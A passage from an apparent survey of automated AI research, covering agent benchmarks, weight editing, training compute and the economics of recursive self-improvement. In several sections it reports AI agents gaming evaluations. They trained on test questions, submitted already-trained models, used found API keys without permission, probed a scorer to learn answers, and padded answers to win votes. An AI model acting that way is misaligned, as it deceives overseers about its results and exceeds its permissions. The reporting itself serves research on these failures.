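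Lin and colleagues tested the final proposals with real training runs, on model sizes and training budgets that the proposer had not seen. For ordinary language models, LM2LM's average proposal reduced the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.3 percent. GPT-6-sol reduced it by about 0.5 percent, even though it could read the records of 300 experiments. But 39 percent of LM2LM's proposals made the small model worse, compared with 70 percent before LM2LM was trained.

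The improvement varied widely between model families. About four-fifths of the average came from the Qwen3 family, which was also the easiest for GPT-6-sol to improve. Without Qwen3, LM2LM's lead is smaller, with an average improvement of 4.4 thousandths of a bit per byte of text against 3.1 for the best alternative. Its proposals made NanoChat models slightly worse on average.

To test transfer to a new model family, the researchers left every Qwen3 experiment out of the training and the records. The proposer still gained 54 thousandths of a bit on Qwen3 models, compared with 22 for GPT-6-sol with records. This is encouraging evidence of a general skill, but Qwen3 was the family with the most room for improvement, and LM2LM won only 62.5 percent of the individual comparisons.

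Data collection and reinforcement learning together cost $56,100, about 0.35% of $16 million. People kept the search manageable by supplying a library of permitted changes, with 40 reviewed kinds for ordinary language models, and by keeping the data, model sizes and tests fixed. The models that LM2LM improved in the final tests had fewer than 500 million parameters. Nobody has yet used its proposals to train a better 27-billion-parameter proposer.

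### Editing weights without training

Editing a model's weights directly is cheaper than a training run, but it had long seemed hopeless. In 2026, researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, by reading and editing its weights. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 percent of them and raised the small model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

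*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had a small model edit its own weights. The model looked at some of them and proposed a change, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program tried the change on practice questions and kept it if the model got more of them right. The best runs raised accuracy on GSM8K from 11.8 to 62.2 percent and on MATH500 from 7.0 to 32.2 percent. One edit to 16 numbers raised MATH500 accuracy to 24.2 percent. A change that small can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so it probably removed something that kept the model from using what it had learned.

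Most of the improvement came from the program that chose which edits to keep. The model's explanations were often nonsense, and one was a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from the end of its answer to a practice question. In one set of runs, random edits did as well as the model's own on GSM8K but worse on MATH500. Ling and colleagues also ran a version in which the original model proposed all the edits and only the model answering the questions changed. This version did about as well on average, so becoming better at solving problems apparently didn't make the model better at improving itself.

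### PostTrainBench: ten hours on one GPU

The other approach is to accept the cost of training and give an agent a fixed budget for a whole project. RE-Bench (2024) compared agents with human experts on research engineering tasks. Most tests of this kind lasted hours, used one or a few GPUs and were scored automatically.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do all the post-training for a small model. An agent gets a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no training data or starter code. The full test pairs each of four models with each of seven benchmarks, and these 28 runs cost up to $840 in GPU time, plus the cost of using the agent's own model.

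In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained models and 51.1 percent for the versions their makers had post-trained. The agent's score was only 5.1 points above the 18.1 percent that the untrained models reached when the prompt included a few worked examples. Agents did best at function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted command. One agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89 percent on this test, while Google's own version, which was trained as a general assistant rather than for this one test, scored 67 percent.

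Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that its maker had already post-trained, or using API keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check runs for forbidden data and substituted models. They gave flagged runs the untrained model's score.

Scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 percent for a specialised system built on GLM-5.2. In an ordinary coding harness, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 percent. Agents tend to stick with their first training method, so the specialised system starts by choosing candidate methods from a library of over 300 papers. Agents also change several things at once and can't tell which one helped, so the system allows only one change per experiment. The agent still works out how to combine the methods,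 but people invented them and collected the papers.

### RSI Arena: ten agents with 1,000 GPU-hours each

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in September and October 2026. Ten frontier models each had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of API credit to turn the same pretrained model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, into an assistant. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The ten models knew that the result would be judged by people and scored on tests, but not which tests, so they could not aim for a single benchmark.

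The researchers measured progress against Nvidia's own post-trained version:

gap closed = (agent's model − pretrained model) / (Nvidia's version − pretrained model)

They calculated this for 12 benchmarks and took the median. They also ran a public website where visitors asked a question, saw two anonymous answers and voted. They computed ratings from the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, correcting for answer length and formatting. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes.

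| Agent | GPU-hours, stage 1 | Gap closed, stage 1 | Rating relative to Nvidia's version, stage 1 | The same, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | +1 | +7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | −56 | −46 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | −69 | −83 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | −70 | −61 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | −92 | −24 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | −112 | −125 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | −113 | −68 |
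| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | −156 | −96 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | −160 | −62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | −207 | −35 |

All ten produced a working assistant. Visitors' ratings, corrected for style, were about the same for GPT-6 Astra's assistant and Nvidia's. Without the correction, Nvidia's led by 21 points. The comparison also somewhat favors the agents, because Nvidia's version ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Muse Spark's model, which reasoned at length, scored 66.7 percent on a 2026 mathematics competition, while Nvidia's scored 21.7 percent.

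The agents used conventional methods. All of them fine-tuned their models on public instruction data, and six then trained on preferences with DPO or similar methods. They spent much of their time on ordinary engineering. Nvidia had never trained the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to teach its model to end its answers. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours on memory errors before writing its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited almost 31 hours in the queue.

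Using more compute did not bring better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, once the model it trained had answered 59 of the 60 questions on Gemini's own test. Visitors still preferred that model to two that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours. GPT-6 Astra used 761 GPU-hours, but by its own account the jobs that produced its final model took only 8.7. The remaining time, about 99 percent, went to other work, including large training runs that it abandoned. Frontier companies also spend more on trials than on final training runs, though the imbalance is less extreme.

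In the second stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 of the comparisons involving its own model, along with the votes on them, and had three more days and 500 GPU-hours. Eight of the ten models then moved closer to Nvidia's version in the ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. GPT-6 Astra's model closed 87 percent of the benchmark gap, up from 76 percent, but the median change on benchmarks was only 2 points.

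Eight of ten models improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Every comparison depends on the rating of Nvidia's version, which had a 95 percent interval of 990 to 1,200 in the first stage. An error of 30 points in that rating would leave only five models improved. The second stage gave the agents more time as well as votes, and no agent worked without votes for comparison. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on its votes, yet its model gained 68 points.

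Some agents also learned to please voters instead of improving the content. The longer answer had won 72 percent of the decisive votes in the first stage, and one agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The median answer from DeepSeek's model, which gained the most, grew from 61 tokens to 508. But length did not explain every gain, since Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. The instructions included nothing about safety, and MiniMax's model became much more willing to help with harmful requests in the second stage.

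The whole study used about 13,000 GPU-hours and would cost about $47,000 at cloud prices. The organizers supplied the pretrained model, the computers and the rules, and had to step in when the agents' memory reservations left GPUs idle. Other researchers had prepared most of the training data. Huang and colleagues point out that the agents trained a separate, smaller model, so the models doing the research did not improve. Each agent also ran only once.

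### Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents

Agents in RSI Arena mostly applied known methods. Anthropic's April 2026 project tested whether agents could find new methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion.

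Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for judging which of two chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for many attempts.

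The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that suited the test questions. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had expected. One agent changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up. The best method did carry over to separate mathematics and coding problems, which is better evidence that it works, but the second method the researchers checked carried over only to mathematics.

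The researchers tried a method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. It had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the small experiment, but here it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's judgments properly, and they did not try the 97 percent method at that scale. So the failure doesn't prove that such discoveries can't transfer to larger models.

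Anthropic describes setting directions as the only meaningful human role in the project. When the researchers gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, the team of agents improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training. People also chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring system, and supplied working code for the older methods.

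A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested agents that post-trained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods significantly reduced these behaviors while largely preserving general ability. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

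### TasteVal: how much compute good choices save

When experiments are expensive, an agent can save money by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. The tested model only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight AI research tasks allows 40 hours of computing on one H100. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

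Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. If the same advantage held for 100 full-size tests of the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model, run one after another, it would cut the time from 174 days to 76 and the cost from $8.3 million to $3.6 million. Nobody has shown that it would. The tasks use one GPU and give quick, precise scores, unlike most frontier research.

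The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models' speed at reaching a good result therefore seems to have improved much faster than their ability to surpass it. The models also cost far less than the experts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, mostly in salary.

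Models have also become better at predicting experimental results, the skill that LM2LM's predictor depends on. On 1,173 experiments from these tasks, the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of assuming the next score will equal the last one and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Experts were still more careful about noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

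Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either. Most submissions combined known methods. The tasks may not require invention, or 40 GPU-hours may be too little compute for it.

People chose the problems and wrote the scoring code. When the researchers hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it is about what one would expect if much of the models' skill depends on having a clear target.

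## How much compute and time a new model takes, 2020 to 2026

In RSI Arena, ten agents each had 1,000 GPU-hours to finish training a model that Nvidia had already pretrained. Making a frontier model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of GPU-hours, so a self-improvement loop that needs a new frontier model every round can run very few rounds.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

OpenAI disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-3. Companies with the largest models have since mostly stopped publishing such figures, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens when it knows both. Otherwise it infers the figure from hardware details or benchmark scores, and it labels its weakest estimates speculative.

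| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis | Cost at the example's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Developer's figure | $0.4 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1–4 × 10²⁵ | Estimate | $14–56 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision estimate | $69 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative estimate | $208 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate | $694 million |

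The last column prices every model on the hypothetical GPU from the first section, at $2 per GPU-hour, so it shows only the growth in compute. The older models actually cost more than this because the chips of their time did less computation per dollar.

Training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, partly because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

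Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million, which is less than the table's figure. The estimate relies on vague public statements by the developer, xAI. It also implies that each chip ran at about 57 percent of its standard peak speed, a very high rate. At 35 percent, the run would take about 400 million GPU-hours and cost $800 million. Lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster, could explain the high rate, but the true cost could easily be well above $490 million.

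Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and there seem to be no comparable public estimates for the leading models of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar cost of about $500 million for current runs and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If training costs kept growing 3.5 times a year from Grok 4, a leading model would cost about $1.7 billion to train in mid-2026.

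Companies may not have stayed on that trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, twice the estimate for Grok 4 a year later. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before it. GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people a few months earlier, and an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

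### Most of the money goes on trials

The final training run accounts for less than half of what a company spends to develop a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two amounts for three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending on research computing to sell shares in Hong Kong. The table adds OLMo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI.

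| Developer or model | Period | Research computing | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OLMo 3 | Whole project | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs. That other computing included experiments at various sizes, generating synthetic training data, basic research and training models it never released.

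Denain and Wu estimated the three company figures by adding up the training compute of each company's released models and converting it to dollars, using a range of assumptions about chip speed and rental prices. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending, and they estimate it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12 percent. But the errors would have to be very large for final runs to make up most of the spending at any of the three companies.

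Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured the OLMo 3 figure in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) by counting the GPU-hours used at each stage. They found that 82.2 percent went to development, which includes failed runs, searches for good settings, and ablations (trials that change or remove one ingredient to see whether it matters). Even in pretraining, where the final runs are largest, development took 68.5 percent. It took 97.5 percent in the next stage, which covers data mixtures and further pretraining, and more than 91 percent in every later stage. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours that the developers used to generate training data on a different type of chip.

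Development used to take a smaller share. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* reports that early experiments used about a fifth of the electricity for Noor, an older Arabic model. Development took about half for the earlier OLMo models described in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025). Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, each of which brings its own choices to test.

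These shares measure money or chip time, not arithmetic. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. (Morrison and colleagues write that counting FLOP would widen the gap between development and final runs, but it would narrow it.)

This split means that AI agents working on recursive self-improvement can save more computing by choosing experiments well than by making the final run more efficient. In the TasteVal tests, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result. If that held for all of OpenAI's experiments in 2024, it would have cut the company's research computing by about half, whereas eliminating the computing used for final runs would have cut it by a tenth.

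Companies behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. The larger share MiniMax devoted to final training runs fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. Copying also takes time, since Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need about three months for a training run.

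### What has to wait for what

This table lists the kinds of work that go into a new frontier model, mostly in the order they happen. Few durations have been published, and the examples come from models of very different sizes.

| Work | Example of how long it takes | What more chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 45 hours for a 486-million-parameter model on one chip | Run unrelated trials at the same time |
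| Larger trials | 42 hours for the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model on 1,000 GPUs | The same, and shorten each trial |
| Final pretraining run | About three months | Shorten it, up to a point |
| Post-training | 198 hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on 512 GPUs | Generate more attempts at once, but not finish a long attempt sooner |
| Evaluation | Seldom published | Run automatic tests side by side |
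| Safety testing | Seldom published | Speed up automatic tests, but not human judgment |

Forethought, a research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that the final training run took three months and that frontier models came out one to two years apart. On those figures, the final run took up between an eighth and a quarter of the cycle. Research on the next model can continue during the run, but discoveries made after it starts generally have to wait for the next one.

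More chips could greatly shorten the final run. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. In theory, it could do all of Grok 4's training in a week, but the run would take longer because so many chips would spend more of their time exchanging data, and very large batches of text make each training step less efficient.

Companies have mostly used extra chips to train larger models rather than to finish training sooner. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, even as chips became faster and more numerous. Post-training also has delays. During OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

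### Why runs should stay under nine months

A company that wants the best possible model by a given date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives the run more days, but with older methods and chips. If those improve at a steady rate g and the company fixes its choices at the start, the useful computing from a run of length T is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms get 3 times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

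On current trends, runs will reach this length around May 2027, though it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029. After that, longer runs would no longer add to the growth in training compute, which would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 unless companies added chips faster.

The same formula is a reason to expect shorter runs if AI speeds up research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, becoming 3 times as efficient every five weeks, the best run length would drop to about 32 days. A nine-month run would produce a model trained with methods long out of date.

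### Can retraining stop the acceleration?

In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought examined an objection to fast recursive self-improvement. The objection is that if every new generation of AI needs months of training, each round of improvement must take months too, however clever the AI researchers are.

He replies that a company can use better algorithms to train either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable model in less time. In his central estimate, once AI has automated AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training then has to become twice as fast too, or it will slow the feedback loop. That takes one more doubling of efficiency, which the company uses to shorten the training run instead of improving the model.

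With retraining, the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the most explosive scenarios most. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also treats training time as a real bottleneck with possible workarounds.

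The delay was much larger in Davidson's simple simulations, in which software initially improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the simulations. This cannot happen in reality, but the figures allow a comparison.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
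|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about when runs get shorter. The 20 percent figure assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so training is already quick when AI takes over the research. In the simulations, research is already very fast but the first run still takes 30 or 100 days. The run-length formula above supports the gradual case, since companies would have a reason to shorten runs as research sped up. If automation arrived suddenly, the longer delays would be more realistic.

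Another generous assumption in the simulations is that new training adds to a model's earlier training, but a company that adopts a new network design usually has to start training from scratch.

### A 100-day run, halved again and again

Suppose the first run takes 100 days and each generation doubles training efficiency. If the company uses every gain to save time, the runs take

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … days

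The runs together take less than 200 days, however many there are. If the company instead uses every gain to train a larger model, each run still takes 100 days, so ten runs take 1,000 days.

The first company finishes quickly only because its models never get better. To get both speed and progress, it has to split its efficiency gains between them. Six doublings per generation raise efficiency 64-fold, so the company can make each run half as long as the last while training each model with the equivalent of 32 times as much computing. The runs still add up to less than 200 days.

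This arithmetic covers only the training runs. People or AI systems must also find six more doublings before each run, and these may take longer to find each time. If evaluation and safety testing add a fixed 30 days per generation, ten generations need 300 days of testing, which is longer than all the training runs combined.

The halving also can't go on for long, because after 20 halvings a 100-day run would last eight seconds. A shorter run needs either fewer training steps or quicker ones. Methods that let a model learn from less text reduce the number of steps, while doing less arithmetic per token makes each step quicker, but only until the chips spend most of their time passing data to each other.

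Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from the whole development cycle. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback from better AI to better research by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result R. If R is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one cycle to the next. Extra chips or researchers speed up progress, but in the simplest version of the model they don't change R. However much research a company does, the growth rate of an improvement's effect can't exceed

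ln R / τ

where τ is the time between an improvement and its use in building the successor. If R is 2 and a cycle takes a year, the effect at most doubles each year. With a three-month cycle, it could double every three months. Nobody has measured R well enough to put a real number into the formula. But τ includes evaluation, safety testing and putting the model to work, so shortening the training run alone would not raise the limit by much.

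### How developers avoid a full run

Reusing a pretrained model takes the least compute. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, Morrison and colleagues report that training the shared base took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into an assistant took another 7,128 GPU-hours (0.6 percent of the base's total), and turning it into a model that reasons at length took 96,561 (8.6 percent). A developer can therefore release several models for little more compute than one requires, but they all share the base's gaps in knowledge. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has, as Yue and colleagues argue, a loop that keeps reusing one base will run out of abilities to sharpen.

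Developers can also continue pretraining an existing model on new text, which adds knowledge as well as skills. But this keeps the old network design, and new training can damage old abilities, as it did with InstructGPT. The damage can build up when each round starts from the last round's weights, as it did in Lin's experiments with small programming models.

Small proxy models let researchers compare ideas with little compute before a large run. This works well when the idea that is better at small scale is also better at large scale, as with the Muon optimizer. But the order can change or the gain can disappear at large scale, as happened when Anthropic tried one of its agents' supervision methods on Claude Sonnet 4.

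To guard against this, developers train models of several sizes to find a *scaling law*, a regular relation between compute and performance, and extend it to the size they want. Suppose an established method reduces a model's loss by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, while a new method starts with a 2 percent lower loss but improves by only 9 percent each time. A developer who tested only the starting size would choose the new method. But it falls slightly behind after a hundredfold increase, and a frontier run may be a million times larger than the first trials.

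The law can also become inaccurate outside the range where it has been tested. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the time horizons (the task lengths that METR measures) of models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Across about four orders of magnitude in compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, but the largest models did somewhat worse than a straight line would predict.

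Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. Correcting for this improved the fit to 95 percent, though some of the bend remained. Scaling laws also usually forecast how well a model will predict text, which is only loosely related to how useful people will find it, as the expensive GPT-4.5 showed.

### Who pays

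OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. About half of its 2025 computing went to research and training, and the rest served its users. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

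Sales haven't covered these costs. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic expected $4.5 billion in revenue and about $9.7 billion in expenses for 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models. Investors had to supply most of the difference. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending had been growing about fourfold each year.

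A very large data center takes about two years to build, so companies must commit money long before they know what their future models will earn. Anthropic's amended share filing of November 10, 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

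Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due. The company is counting on further growth or new investors.

The headline total is a poor measure of what Anthropic will pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of an earlier total of $895 billion came with conditions or rights to cancel. But EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. The commitments also cover serving customers, so they don't show how much Anthropic will spend on new models.

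### If compute grows more slowly

According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown fivefold each year, while the capacity of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold. Leading developers can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. But a developer that started with an eighth of the world's AI compute and doubled its share every year would be using all of it after three years.

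Money could run short before chips do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if revenue disappoints, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also name electricity and general economic growth as possible limits. But they describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing.

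Whitfill and colleagues estimated what a slowdown would do to AI progress. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates for years. In their model, experiments produce better algorithms, and algorithms and training compute together produce longer time horizons. It follows that

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

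If compute growth halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14. OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 show growth slowing after about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than they would without the slowdown. The delays would be longer if larger models gain less from extra compute, as the bend in the Llama and Qwen results suggests they may.

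The forecast's dates are probably too late. It starts from a doubling time of seven months, but by another estimate, time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. The length of the delay depends more on the assumption that compute for experiments is the only limit on finding better algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent. They did not model AI systems that do the researchers' work, and economists disagree about how much such systems could make up for scarce chips.

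## The dispute over compute and data bottlenecks, 2023 to 2026

Suppose AI systems could do all the thinking that AI research requires, in as many copies as a company wanted, while the company's stock of chips stayed the same. Progress might keep speeding up, because each better model would also be a better researcher. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion*, since better software alone would drive it. Progress might instead stall, because all the copies would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

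Formal models of the question date to at least 2023, when Tom Davidson published one for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The argument since then has depended on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### How far labor can replace compute

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor gets 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a company minimizing its costs raises its ratio of labor to compute by σ percent. Careful thought can replace many experiments if σ is high, but if it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

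The usual formula for research output, with labor L and compute K, is

output = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are only an example. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^0.55 × K^0.45.) If both inputs start at 1, so does output. The table shows how output changes when labor grows and compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Unlimited labor |
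|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 318 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45). As L grows, 0.55/L approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Any elasticity below 1 gives a similar ceiling. AI can keep improving under a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling limits the pace, which then falls as ideas get harder to find.

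Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on σ. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research output and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percent of improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labor grows along with A.

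If σ is above 1, research output can grow as fast as labor, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, labor counts only in proportion to its weight, which is 0.55 here, so the condition is φ + 0.55λ > 1. With invented values of φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, progress explodes in the first case (1.1) but not in the second (0.74). If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. But then a fixed team of people could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

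### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, from how AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips. Their data covered 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labor and compute are good substitutes.

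They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

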